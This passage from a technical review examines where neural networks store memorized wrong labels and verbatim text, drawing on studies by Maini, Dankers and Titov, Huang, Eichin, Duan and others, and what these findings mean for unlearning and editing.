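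In a second, more telling experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The reset layer had not been retrained on those images, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce the wrong labels.

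If the wrong labels don't come back, the result is inconclusive. The reset layer may have held them, or retraining may have settled on a different solution that doesn't use what the other layers hold. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% while one layer was retraining and then fell below 10%.

Maini and colleagues next searched for individual neurons. For each image, they switched off neurons one at a time until the network's answer changed, each time choosing the neuron whose removal would most raise the loss on that image while doing little damage elsewhere. (In convolutional layers, a "neuron" here means a whole channel, the output of one filter across the image.) Changing the answer took 5.1 removals on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were in many layers, and removing those for a mislabelled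 image did less harm to the rest of the training set than removing those for a correctly labelled one.

The paper concludes that a handful of neurons store each wrong label, but the number the search must remove to change an answer also depends on that answer's lead over the alternatives. Suppose the lead is 1 for a wrong label, which has to compete with the evidence for the true class, and 3 for a correct one. If each removal lowers the lead by 0.2, the search must remove about 5 neurons for the wrong label and 15 for the correct one. The counts would differ even if the network stored both kinds of label across equally many neurons.

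The researchers also chose in advance where memorization would go. In example-tied dropout, some neurons are always active during training, and each training image has a few additional neurons that are active only when that image comes up. When the researchers switched off all the image-specific neurons after training on CIFAR-10, the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on training images whose labels hadn't been changed fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the unchanged images that the network now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous, or had been mislabelled in the original dataset. This fits Feldman's argument that rare examples need memorizing too. The experiment doesn't show where an ordinary network would have stored the wrong labels.

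### Twelve language tasks

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, studied the same question in language models. They used 12 classification tasks, each with 2,500 to 16,000 training texts. Five test general language understanding, for example whether one sentence follows from another. The other seven cover sentiment and emotion, hate speech, and topics. For each task, they changed the labels of 15% of the training texts at random and fine-tuned four 12-layer models of similar size: BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m.

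They also fine-tuned a counterpart to each model on the original labels, with the same random settings. The counterpart was trained on the same texts but had no wrong labels to memorize, a comparison that the studies of memorized passages lack.

The first of their four localization methods, layer swapping, replaces one or more neighbouring layers of the memorizing model with those of its twin. The second, layer retraining, follows Maini and colleagues, except that it resets the layers to the weights they had before fine-tuning and then trains them on correctly labelled texts for five passes. For both methods the score is the memorization error, the share of mislabelled texts for which the model no longer gives the wrong label. The researchers scaled it so that changing all 12 layers gives 1, and they tried all 78 runs of neighbouring layers.

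Forgetting gradients measure how strongly each layer would change if the model were trained to forget the wrong labels. The method calculates the gradient of the negative loss on the mislabelled texts and adds up its absolute values in each layer. Probing trains a small separate network to predict whether a text has a wrong label from the state after each layer. If the probe does much better after layer 6 than after layer 5, layer 6 gets a high score.

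### Checking the methods

Before using these methods, Dankers and Titov tested them on models in which they had restricted memorization to two layers. They fine-tuned each model on two tasks at once. Training on the first task, which had correct labels, could change the whole model. Training on the second, which had wrong labels, could change only layers 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12. A method passed if the layer it ranked highest was one of the two. Random guessing would pass one time in six.

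Swapping and retraining were almost always right, while gradients and probing were right just over 60% of the time. On Pythia, gradients were barely better than guessing, and adjusting the calculation didn't help. Dankers and Titov advise against relying on gradients alone. Much of Stoehr and colleagues' evidence that verbatim text depends on lower layers comes from gradients.

As Dankers and Titov point out, the test favours the two methods that did best, swapping and retraining. It confines memorization by freezing whole layers, and both methods also work on whole layers. They could do much worse if a model stored a label in a few neurons in each of eight layers. The test also checks only whether a method can find a memorization site when there is one. Later tests check the same thing with planted text.

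### How many layers, and which

In the ordinary fine-tuned models, no single layer mattered much. Even when Dankers and Titov replaced the most damaging layer for each combination of model and task, the memorization error was mostly below 15%. In the two tasks they show in detail, both with OPT, they had to replace 7 to 10 neighbouring layers to reverse the memorization fully. Swapping layers caused an average error of only 0.3% on the correctly labelled texts, so it had not simply broken the models.

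The most important layers varied with the task. For textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), changing the early layers had the largest effect. For the sentiment of film reviews, the very first layers and some middle layers mattered most. Early layers were more important overall, particularly for the language-understanding tasks, although in one hate-speech task importance rose slightly towards the final layers.

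To compare so many results, the researchers condensed each set of layer scores into a memorization centre of gravity. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight of layer $i$, scaled so that the weights add up to 1, then for 12 layers

$$\text{M-CoG}=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\alpha_i\, i.$$

If a four-layer model has memorization errors of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, dividing each by their sum of 2 gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The centre of gravity is then $0.4\cdot1+0.3\cdot2+0.2\cdot3+0.1\cdot4=2.0$. Equal weights would give 2.5, so this model has more of its weight in the early layers. But a model with half its weight on layer 1 and half on layer 4 would also score 2.5, so the centre of gravity is useful for ranking tasks but not for deciding which layer to edit.

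In the 12-layer models, the values were near 6.5, which equal weights would give, and most were slightly lower, towards the early layers. The tasks ranked in a similar order across models. With layer retraining, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Gradients gave similar results to swapping and retraining, despite their poor result in the control test, while probing gave more weight to later layers.

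### Following the texts through the layers

To see why early layers had more influence, Dankers and Titov tracked the mislabelled texts through the network. Take texts whose true class is $b$ and whose wrong label is $a$. At each layer, the centroid of a class is the average internal state of its texts. Call the two centroids $c_a$ and $c_b$. The position of a text with state $h$ on the line between them is

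$$t=\frac{(h-c_a)\cdot(c_b-c_a)}{\lVert c_b-c_a\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 at the centroid of the true class and 0 at that of the wrong one. If $c_a=(0,0)$, $c_b=(4,0)$ and $h=(3,2)$, then $t=12/16=0.75$ and the text is still nearer its true class. If the state at a later layer is $(1,2)$ and the centroids haven't moved, $t$ is 0.25 and the text has crossed over.

The mislabelled texts moved gradually, starting in the first layers, which explains why intervening early works better. Replacing the bottom six layers with the twin's kept the mislabelled texts nearer their true class in all 12 tasks. Replacing the top six had a similar effect in only a few tasks, because in many the texts had already crossed to the wrong class's side by then. Projecting a state of 768 numbers onto one line leaves out most of what happens in it, and Dankers and Titov use the projection only to interpret their other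 results. Separate probes for the true and the wrong label ranked the tasks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

The crossing came late in tasks where the model generalized well. Across all models, accuracy on new texts had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the layer of the crossing and 0.54 with the centre of gravity. Within single models, the correlations were mostly higher, up to 0.90. There were only twelve tasks, however, and most of those with the latest crossings had more than two classes. The researchers therefore reduced these tasks to their two most common classes and trained again. The crossing then came 0.85 layers earlier on average, but the tasks still differed clearly from the language-understanding group.

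So the view from image classification also holds for language models, but more strongly for some tasks than others. A possible explanation is that a model that generalizes well first works out the true class using shared rules, and then has to override that result to produce the wrong label. On a hard task with 2,500 examples, the model may have few such rules and memorize many of the correct labels too. This fits the finding that the probes were worst at distinguishing mislabelled from correctly labelled texts in the language-understanding tasks.

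The greater importance of early layers may be specific to 12-layer models. In a 24-layer OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, swapping had the most effect in the middle layers and much less in the lowest ones. The order of the tasks was similar to that in the smaller models, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.87.

### The right answer underneath

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, looked more closely at what a wrong label overrides. They trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition, with 5% of the sums wrong, and on questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". On both tasks the models learned to answer new questions almost perfectly. For a training example like $3012+2473=7143$, the addition model at first predicted the correct result, 5485, which it had never seen for that sum. Only later in training did it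 switch to 7143. (The study analyses the first digit of the answer, on which the remaining digits largely depend.)

Even after the switch, the model kept calculating the correct result. When the researchers converted the state after each layer into a prediction, the third of the four layers gave the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the wrong label for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. Baldock and colleagues described the same order, with the correct answer appearing before the wrong label. The result also fits Dankers and Titov's correlation, because these models generalized almost perfectly and the wrong labels overtook the correct answers only near the last layer.

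Yet the model didn't store the wrong answers as simple entries in the top layer. In the two-fact task, removing the intermediate result (that Adam's mentor is Drew, say) from the internal state also made the model worse at giving its memorized wrong answer, even though it could in principle have memorized that answer directly from the question. Switching off important attention heads weakened the memorized answers less than the correct ones. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that the model spreads each memory over several inputs and intermediate results.

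In the addition model, the general behaviour of some neurons barely changed after memorization, apart from small exceptions for individual sums. One neuron's activation for $3536+4028$ fell from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped the model give the memorized answer, 6108, instead of 7564. Deleting such a neuron to remove the memory could also impair ordinary addition, because the neuron takes part in both.

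### Would a local edit erase the label?

Dankers and Titov infer from their results that a local change to the weights doesn't necessarily erase a memory, even if the output label changes. For example, if each of 12 layers adds 1 to the wrong label's score and the true label scores 9, the wrong label wins 12 to 9. Removing one layer's contribution lowers the wrong label's score to 11, which doesn't change the output. Removing four lowers it to 8, and the model answers correctly, although two thirds of the memory remains. If further training then strengthened each remaining contribution by 15%, the wrong label would score 9.2 and win again.

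Dankers and Titov replaced layers and observed the output. They didn't test whether they could recover a label after training the model to forget it. The strongest direct evidence comes from Maini and colleagues, who reset one layer and retrained it only on correct labels. Their networks gave the wrong labels again, so erasing that layer had not erased the memory.

In an extreme case of suppression, Du and colleagues copied feed-forward activations from before memorization into the finished addition model as it ran. The model became much less able to produce the memorized wrong answers but still solved new sums. Its weights had not changed, so the wrong answers were still stored in them.

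*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) has a similar example with whole classes of images, in which a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained further on nine of the ten classes. When all the weights could change, it still recognized images of the missing class 48% of the time on average. When only the last layer could change, it never did, and its accuracy on the other classes was 93.2%, close to the 94.7% of a network that had never seen the missing class. Judged by its output, the second version had completely forgotten the class, even though every layer below the last was unchanged. *Erased, but Not Gone* likewise found that networks could score low on the forget set and high on the retain set while their internal states still held much of the supposedly forgotten information.

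These results justify the warning for edits to a single layer, but they don't show that every small edit fails. A small set of neurons spread across many layers, like those Maini and colleagues found, might hold the whole memory. To find out, researchers would have to remove those neurons and then try to bring the label back. Dankers and Titov also suggest that dispersed memories may explain why further training so easily reverses safety measures in language models, but they don't test this.

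### From a label to a passage

Dankers and Titov say they can't guarantee that models treat real exceptions the same way as flipped labels, which are artificial. In sentiment analysis, a real exception might be a sarcastic review, whose positive words carry a negative meaning. Unlike a random label, sarcasm is something a model can partly learn from other reviews.

Their results are also averages over all the mislabelled texts of a task. If a model kept one text's label in layer 2 and another's in layer 9, the average could look like storage spread over the whole network. The single-layer result counts somewhat against this, since replacing a layer that held many labels on its own would have caused a large error. But if each of the 12 layers held one twelfth of the labels, replacing any one layer would cause an error of only about 8%, well within the 15% they observed. They describe their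 evidence on individual texts as preliminary. They also consider swapping and retraining better for ruling layers out than for proving that a layer matters, and advise caution with the exact scores.

None of these experiments tests verbatim text. A wrong label in a two-class task is a single bit, which the model outputs once, after reading the whole input. If a model that had never seen a passage gave each of its next fifty tokens a probability of 1 in 8, memorizing them would take about 150 bits. The model would also have to retrieve the tokens one at a time, with each one changing the context used to retrieve the next. A wrong label also contradicts what the model has learned from other examples, whereas most words in a memorized paragraph fit ordinary grammar and usage. With memorized text, there may be no "true class" for the model to move away from, and so no reason to expect the same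 gradual shift across the layers.

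## Experiments that control or follow training

For ordinary text, the most reliable way to find out how a model would behave without training on a passage is to train a second model without that passage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, reduced the compute needed by starting both models from the same partly trained model.

### Two copies of one checkpoint

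Pythia's developers published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Huang and colleagues used checkpoints of the models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In the basic design, two copies of a checkpoint continued training on the same upcoming portion of the Pile. The control model trained on the original data alone, while the treatment model trained on a version in which a new passage replaced an example at regular intervals. In the main comparisons, the new passages made up less than 0.04% of the data, so the two models differed little except in whether they had trained on those passages.

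The 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, came from news articles, Wikipedia, research papers, novels and program code published after the Pile's cut-off date. None shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. A second set contained the same tokens in random order. To measure memorization, the researchers prompted a model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a passage and recorded the longest run of correct tokens that followed.

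### A single exposure

In the first experiment, the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models saw a passage once, in the first of 200 training steps. Memory of it peaked 25 to 100 steps later, probably because the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) carries part of each gradient into later steps. With 128 examples per step, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could repeat only 12±3.7 tokens even at the peak, averaged over 16 passages, compared with 5±1 for shuffled text. It could repeat more with smaller batches, since the passage then contributed more to each update. Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per step and about half the learning rate, so the experiment made memorization easier than usual. The researchers conclude that models below this size are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

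Yet Pythia can recite some text that seems to occur only once or twice in its training data. Huang and colleagues sampled text that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized and examined the rarest 6% by hand. Of these, 54% followed a template whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, 21% were variants of other texts with different spacing, punctuation or wording, 17% were number series or repetitions, and 8% combined common phrases. Either a search for exact copies had missed near-duplicates, or a checkpoint saved before the text appeared in training could already produce it or something close.

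The Hubble models provide independent evidence. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from little-read books into the training data, left out similar passages, and tested whether a model's loss could distinguish the two groups. They used their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. When the data contained one copy of an inserted passage, that passage had the lower loss in 53.9% of random pairs, where chance is 50%. This rose to 73.2% with 16 copies and 99.6% with 64. One exposure therefore leaves a barely detectable trace on average, though a few passages could be exceptions.

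### Later checkpoints and shuffled text

Huang and colleagues then compared checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, using the same learning rate for each. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches of the new passages. The 2.8-billion-parameter model also memorized more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Models that predict language better therefore seem to memorize it better too.

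Shuffled text was harder to memorize than the original in nearly every comparison. The exception was the 2.8-billion-parameter model at step 10,000. The gap narrowed when passages recurred more often. The researchers take this as evidence that models don't recall a passage mainly by a unique identifier, such as its combination of rare words. If models did, shuffled text should be easier to memorize, because it is full of unusual combinations.

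But counting tokens understates how much of a shuffled passage a model has stored. At a probability of 1 in 8, as in the earlier estimate, an ordinary token takes 3 bits to memorize, while a shuffled token with a probability of 1 in 4,096 takes 12. Forty ordinary tokens and ten shuffled ones would then both take 120 bits. So the model didn't necessarily store less when the runs were shorter, and the perplexity of memorized shuffled passages fell faster during training. Later checkpoints were better at memorizing both ordinary and shuffled text. Better prediction could also explain the improvement on ordinary text, but it is a less convincing explanation for shuffled text. Huang and colleagues suggest that models acquire a general ability to store strings by training on material such as web addresses and identifiers.

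### Which tokens depend on the prompt

The researchers used activation patching to find out how much of a recitation the prompt controls. They gave the treatment model the prompt and the first part of the memorized continuation. They then replaced the model's state at one prompt token and one layer with the state from a random Pile text at the same position, and checked whether the next-token prediction changed. They repeated this for every prompt token at every layer.

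The causal dependency score of a memorized token is the highest rate at which any one of these replacements makes the model miss it. For example, if replacing the state at the word "email" in layer 3 makes the model miss the token 80% of the time, and no other replacement does so more often, the score is 0.8. A score of 0 means no single replacement ever makes the model miss the token. The first token of the continuation always scores 1, because the model computes that prediction directly from the last layer's state at the end of the prompt.

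Many later tokens didn't depend on the prompt, and a smaller share did as the recitation went on. Those that didn't often depended on nearby grammar instead, as a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one. When a token did depend on the prompt, it often did so through the middle layers, which suggests that the cue is closer to meaning than to exact wording. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel with "perfectly normal, thank you very much" even when the prompt named "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one". It departed from the novel's text when the prompt named "Mr and Mrs Kingsley", or when "proud to say" became "glad to say".

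Huang and colleagues infer that the model may memorize only some of the tokens and fill in the rest with its general language ability. The score can't establish this, because the tokens already recited stay in the context. A model could memorize every token as a chain, with each few tokens cueing the next. The thirtieth token would then depend on the few before it and not on the prompt. This would fit the short-range attention that Dentan and colleagues found for recalled passages. The score can also be too low if two prompt tokens carry the same cue, because the experiment replaces only one state at a time.

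### Moving states between the two models

The control model gives a more direct test of what general language ability contributes. Huang and colleagues took about 2,000 tokens from 120 passages, some of them shuffled, that the 160-million-parameter treatment model could recite. The control model, which was not trained on the passages, predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly. An ideal unlearned model should still predict that 25%.

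For the other 75%, the researchers copied states at the prompt tokens from the treatment model into the control model, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's state made the control model produce the next memorized token 85% of the time, which shows that the two models' states are largely interchangeable. Some interventions produced two memorized tokens in a row, but almost none produced four.

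The researchers interpret this as a sign that the memory is spread across tokens. The result shows that no single prompt state they copied holds the whole continuation, but not that the memory is spread across the weights. Even if one feed-forward layer held the entire passage, the control model would lack that layer's memory when it processed the first new token, and would soon stop reciting.

They also asked whether a layer of the treatment model does anything that the control model's own layer couldn't do. For a feed-forward block, they compared three success rates:

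- $p_{\text{none}}$: they copy everything that reaches the layer's output except the block's own contribution.
- $p_{\text{in}}$: they also give the block the treatment model's input, which the control model's weights then process.
- $p_{\text{out}}$: they copy the output of the treatment model's block.

The reuse ratio is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}.$$

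If the three rates are 10%, 30% and 50%, $R$ is 0.5, so the control model's weights reproduce half of what the treatment model's block adds. The same comparison works for attention. $R$ was above 0.5 in most layers, but only about 0.3 for the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4, counting from zero. Huang and colleagues think these low layers probably hold memorized information, which agrees with Stoehr and colleagues' gradient results.

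A ratio of 50% is a rather loose standard for "shared", because the control weights may reproduce only half of the block's contribution. The measurements also cover only the next token, in a 12-layer model that is tiny by current standards.

Another experiment separates storage from retrieval more clearly. The researchers froze the attention weights of a 160-million-parameter checkpoint and trained only the feed-forward weights. When a passage occurred once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a fully trainable model. Training only the attention weights didn't work, but they make up just 17% of the model, compared with 35% for the feed-forward weights. At one occurrence in 50,000 examples, neither version memorized the passages. So attention has to bring the right information together, as Nguyen and colleagues found with binary strings,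 but it can often do this using what it learned from other text.

### Does shared computation make removal hard?

Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorization is intertwined with general language ability and will therefore be very difficult to remove without degrading the model. They also report that several existing unlearning methods failed under varied prompts.

The patching results don't support the conclusion about removal. In the earlier example, a cue $c$, a stored preference $s$ and an amplifier $g$ together determine a token. Suppose the treatment and control models have the same $c$ and $g$, but $s$ is 1 in the treatment model and 0 in the control. If researchers copy the state just after $s$ from the treatment model into the control, the control will produce the memorized token using its own amplifier. The models share most of the computation, yet setting $s$ to 0 in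 the treatment model removes the memory and harms nothing else. How hard removal is depends on whether the weights that store the difference are also used for other text.

The experiment shows that a harmless change exists, because subtracting the difference between the two models' weights from the treatment model gives the control model, which has no memory of the passages and is just as good at language. How to find such a change with only the treatment model is an open problem, and the study doesn't map how the difference is distributed over the weights. Training methods such as memorization sinks try to avoid the search by giving memorized text its own neurons from the start.

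If general ability fills in much of a passage, unlearning may have less to remove, because it would need to erase only the tokens that the control model gets wrong. Theory also shows that more memorization doesn't always make removal harder. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) proves, for a two-layer image network with adjustable noise, that stronger memorization widens the range of settings in which unlearning works stably. The network fits the idiosyncratic details of noisier examples, and those are easier to forget. Such a network is very different from a language model, however.

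Recitation in general can also be easier to suppress than the argument suggests. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, looked for attention heads that a model could lose without predicting Wikipedia text any worse. They didn't use memorized passages in the search. These are the results of switching the heads off, with memorization measured on 32-token continuations:

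| Model | Heads switched off | Passages recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 → 473 | 10.08 → 9.16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 7.56 → 7.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 6.90 → 6.73 |

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads also stopped most of the recitation, but it raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 147. Switching off a different set of heads, chosen with another benchmark, also reduced recitation substantially. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorization is distributed across attention.

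The side effects may be larger than the table indicates. The researchers measured performance only on the benchmark they had used to choose the heads, and the lower perplexity may mean that the pruned models had become specialized in Wikipedia text. The feed-forward weights didn't change, so the text may still be stored in them. The experiment is evidence that memorized text can be suppressed with little loss in performance on one measure, but it provides little evidence about whether the text was erased.

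The best support for Huang and colleagues comes from attempts to remove particular passages. Wei and colleagues took text that appeared 256 times in Hubble's training data, marked half of it for removal and tried to keep the other half. They applied three unlearning methods to the largest model, with many settings, and compared the results with a matching model trained without any of the inserted text. No method matched that model on the half marked for removal while preserving the other half. All three also damaged the model's memory of the text it was supposed to keep, and the general pattern was the same when the researchers used that text as the retain set. The result confirms that selective removal is currently much harder than a general reduction in recitation, though tests of three methods can't establish a limit for all future ones.

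### Following a passage's loss through training

Huang and colleagues compared the two models at the end of training. In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin and colleagues looked at what happens along the way, in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method splits the change in a passage's loss at one training step into parts that come from different sources:

$$\Delta L(x)=-\sum_{\rho}\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u_\rho\rVert\cos\big(\Phi(x),u_\rho\big)$$

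Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on passage $x$, averaged over the path from the old weights to the new ones. Each $u_\rho$ is the part of the update from one source, such as a single training text or weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The three factors are how sensitive the passage's loss is to changes in the weights, how large the change is, and how well the two directions match. The optimizer subtracts the update, so a positive match lowers the loss.

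Suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 2. Training on it once contributes an update of size 0.1 with an alignment of 0.35, which lowers the passage's loss by 0.07. If the other data in each later step contribute an update of size 1 with an alignment of −0.01, the passage's loss rises by 0.02 per step, and the reduction is gone after four steps. The passage then needs to recur to stay memorized. If the later updates have an alignment of zero, the reduction remains.

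In the 1-billion-parameter model, recited passages (those with more than five copies) had an average alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates through most of training. The average was about 0.25 for recollected passages and about 0.18 for non-memorized text. These values are well below 1 partly because the optimizer rescales the change to each weight. Other training data began to put pressure on recited passages around step 256, and this pressure grew until the end of training. Other data put little pressure on recollected passages, and Eichin and colleagues suggest that these passages occupy directions in weight space that other text rarely disturbs.

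Survivorship could also explain part of that difference. A passage with only a few copies can end up in the memorized group only if later training mostly doesn't interfere with it, while one with hundreds of copies can survive constant interference. The study compares passages that Pythia did and didn't memorize, so it can't separate the effects of training from differences between the texts. Its measurements are also approximate, because Pythia's checkpoints lack the optimizer's running averages. The study therefore simulated one update at each checkpoint with the passages included, instead of reconstructing the effects of the original occurrences.

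The loss on memorized text fell below that of the control groups within the first 1% of training, by step 256 for recited passages and by step 1,000 for recollected ones. By step 10,000, about when its performance on a grammar test first levelled off, the 1-billion-parameter model predicted more than 80% of the memorized tokens correctly. In the experiments with wrong labels, by contrast, models usually generalized first and memorized later. This difference probably arises because most of a memorized paragraph agrees with the grammar the model is learning.

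### Predicting what a model will memorize

If the difference appears this early, developers might be able to spot risky passages before training ends. Eichin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish 64 memorized passages from 64 others, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the passage's loss alone gave 84.4% accuracy at step 10,000, and adding the factors from the decomposition raised this to 90.6%. By step 40,000, the combined classifier reached 96.1%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 10,000, accuracy was 77.3% with loss alone and 88.3% with the factors added.

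The improvement from 84.4% to 90.6% amounts to eight of the 128 passages. Half of the passages were memorized, a far larger share than a developer would encounter. In Huang and colleagues' random sample of the Pile, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized about 9 in 1,000 stretches of text. A classifier that was 88% accurate on both memorized and unmemorized text would flag roughly 8 of those 9, along with more than 100 of the other 991. It could help a developer decide which passages to examine further, but not which to delete automatically.

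### Lower layers and a few weights

When Eichin and colleagues divided the contributions by layer, they found that memorized passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers and most aligned with their own updates there. This alignment was strongest in the feed-forward blocks. Other training data eroded recited passages mainly in the lowest four layers. These findings agree with Huang and colleagues' patching results and Stoehr and colleagues' gradient results. However, Eichin and colleagues also relied on gradients, which did poorly in Dankers and Titov's control test.

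The researchers therefore checked their result by ablation. They ranked individual weights by how much they had contributed to lowering the loss on the 64 memorized passages, then zeroed the highest-ranked ones. With rankings from step 2,000, zeroing 0.02% of the weights outside the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) eliminated nearly all recitation by the finished 1-billion-parameter model. With rankings from later in training, zeroing 0.002% (at most about 20,000 weights) was enough. The smaller interventions raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1, an increase in perplexity of at most about 10%. Zeroing highly ranked weights in the embeddings damaged both recitation and general performance.

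Most of the selected weights were in attention layers, even though the feed-forward blocks showed the strongest overall alignment. Disabling the first head of the first layer left only 5 of 32 recited passages and 1 of 32 recollected ones extractable. It also raised the loss on control text by about 0.25, which increases perplexity by about 28%. No single head tested had this effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, but removing a small set of individual weights still worked in models with up to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested.

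These results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the entanglement claim, because changing a tiny set of weights can stop recitation with modest side effects. But a head that affects almost all of the passages is probably part of a common retrieval path, like the gate in the two-neuron example. The researchers selected the weights using the same 64 passages on which they tested them. They didn't try to remove one passage while keeping another, or to bring the text back by further training. They claim to have found where the memories are, but their evidence shows only that recitation needs these weights.

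### Dose and timing

In Huang and colleagues' sample, the typical text memorized by the 160-million-parameter model occurred about once in 25,000 training examples, compared with about once in 110,000 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. How memorization grows with the number of copies also depends on the training method. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* found that when models learned to fill gaps in text, verbatim extraction grew roughly linearly with the number of repetitions, rather than with its logarithm.

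Wei and colleagues tested how the timing of exposure affects memorization by training six 1-billion-parameter Hubble models on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted the test material during only one half or one quarter of training. When the material appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization in their tests. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models learned the material and then lost it after it stopped appearing. When the material appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than a model that had seen it throughout training.

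This is better evidence for forgetting than the gradient measurements, because the researchers chose the material and when to train on it. It also fits Eichin and colleagues' finding that recited text needs repetition to stay memorized. Developers can use it by placing sensitive text early in training, without having to find the weights that store the text. But the tests measured only losses, answers and choices between alternatives, so information from the early material may still be recoverable from the weights.

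### Passages that seem forgotten

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, argue that models can retain some text after seeing it only once. They studied Pythia 1B and the 7-billion-parameter Amber, using deduplicated training data. They kept only sequences that a standard compression program shrank by less than 20%, which excludes simple repetitions. They counted the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's 64-token continuation into the original, rather than requiring an exact match.

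The models had not memorized the vast majority of these sequences. For the rest, the number of edits went up and down between checkpoints but did not rise overall. For some sequences, the model's output was more than 50 edits away from the original at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 away at some point in the next 10,000 steps, with no known repetition in between. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They suspected that the text had been in the weights all along, and that further training had shifted the weights enough for the model to reproduce it.

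To test this, they added a small random number, with a typical size of 0.002, to every weight of the step-10,000 model. They did this 200 times and kept the best result for each sequence. This recovered many of the latent sequences, but not sequences that the model hadn't yet seen or had seen but never memorized. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model at each of four levels of randomness didn't reliably recover the latent sequences, so the number of attempts alone doesn't explain the effect.

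The claim about a single exposure is much weaker. The researchers counted another text as a repeat only if it shared an unbroken match of length 30 or more, which can miss near-duplicates. Two of their examples, an automatic message directing Spanish speakers to another Ubuntu chat channel and a blog's disclaimer about product claims, look like boilerplate that occurs in many slightly different versions. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of text was behind apparent one-time memorization. Variants may therefore have reinforced some of the sequences before or after step 10,000.

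Selection also explains part of the apparent conflict with Hubble. Duan and colleagues focus on the few sequences that survived or reappeared, while Hubble reports results for all the inserted material. Both results can be correct, because most of the text can fade while a few sequences persist.

The recovery by random noise doesn't depend on the number of exposures. However the text got into the step-10,000 model, its ordinary output didn't reveal the text, and small changes to the weights that contained no information about the text brought it back. Latent sequences also had a much lower loss than sequences the model hadn't memorized, so developers could look for them without altering the weights. Duan and colleagues tested models in ordinary training, not models that had undergone unlearning, but both checks would take little compute to run after an unlearning procedure.

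## Unlearning trials aimed at located weights

The most direct way to find out whether localization helps unlearning is to try it. Researchers select some weights with a localization method, unlearn by changing only those weights, and compare the result with unlearning that can change every weight. For gradient difference, this means multiplying the update by a mask $m$, which is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for all others:

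$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,m\odot\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_f)-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_r)\big)$$

A fair trial also needs a run that changes an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Restricting an update to any subset of weights can limit side effects, so a better result than unrestricted training doesn't show that the selected weights hold the target material.

### Editing facts where tracing doesn't find them

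Researchers first ran such trials on fact editing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the assumption that the best layer to edit is the one where causal tracing finds the fact. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect of the feed-forward blocks, then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the rewrite score is

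$$\frac{p'-p}{1-p}.$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Sweden" as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90.

The tracing results were almost useless for predicting this score. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and at most layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

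These percentages overstate the case. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact by minimizing the probability of the true answer. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

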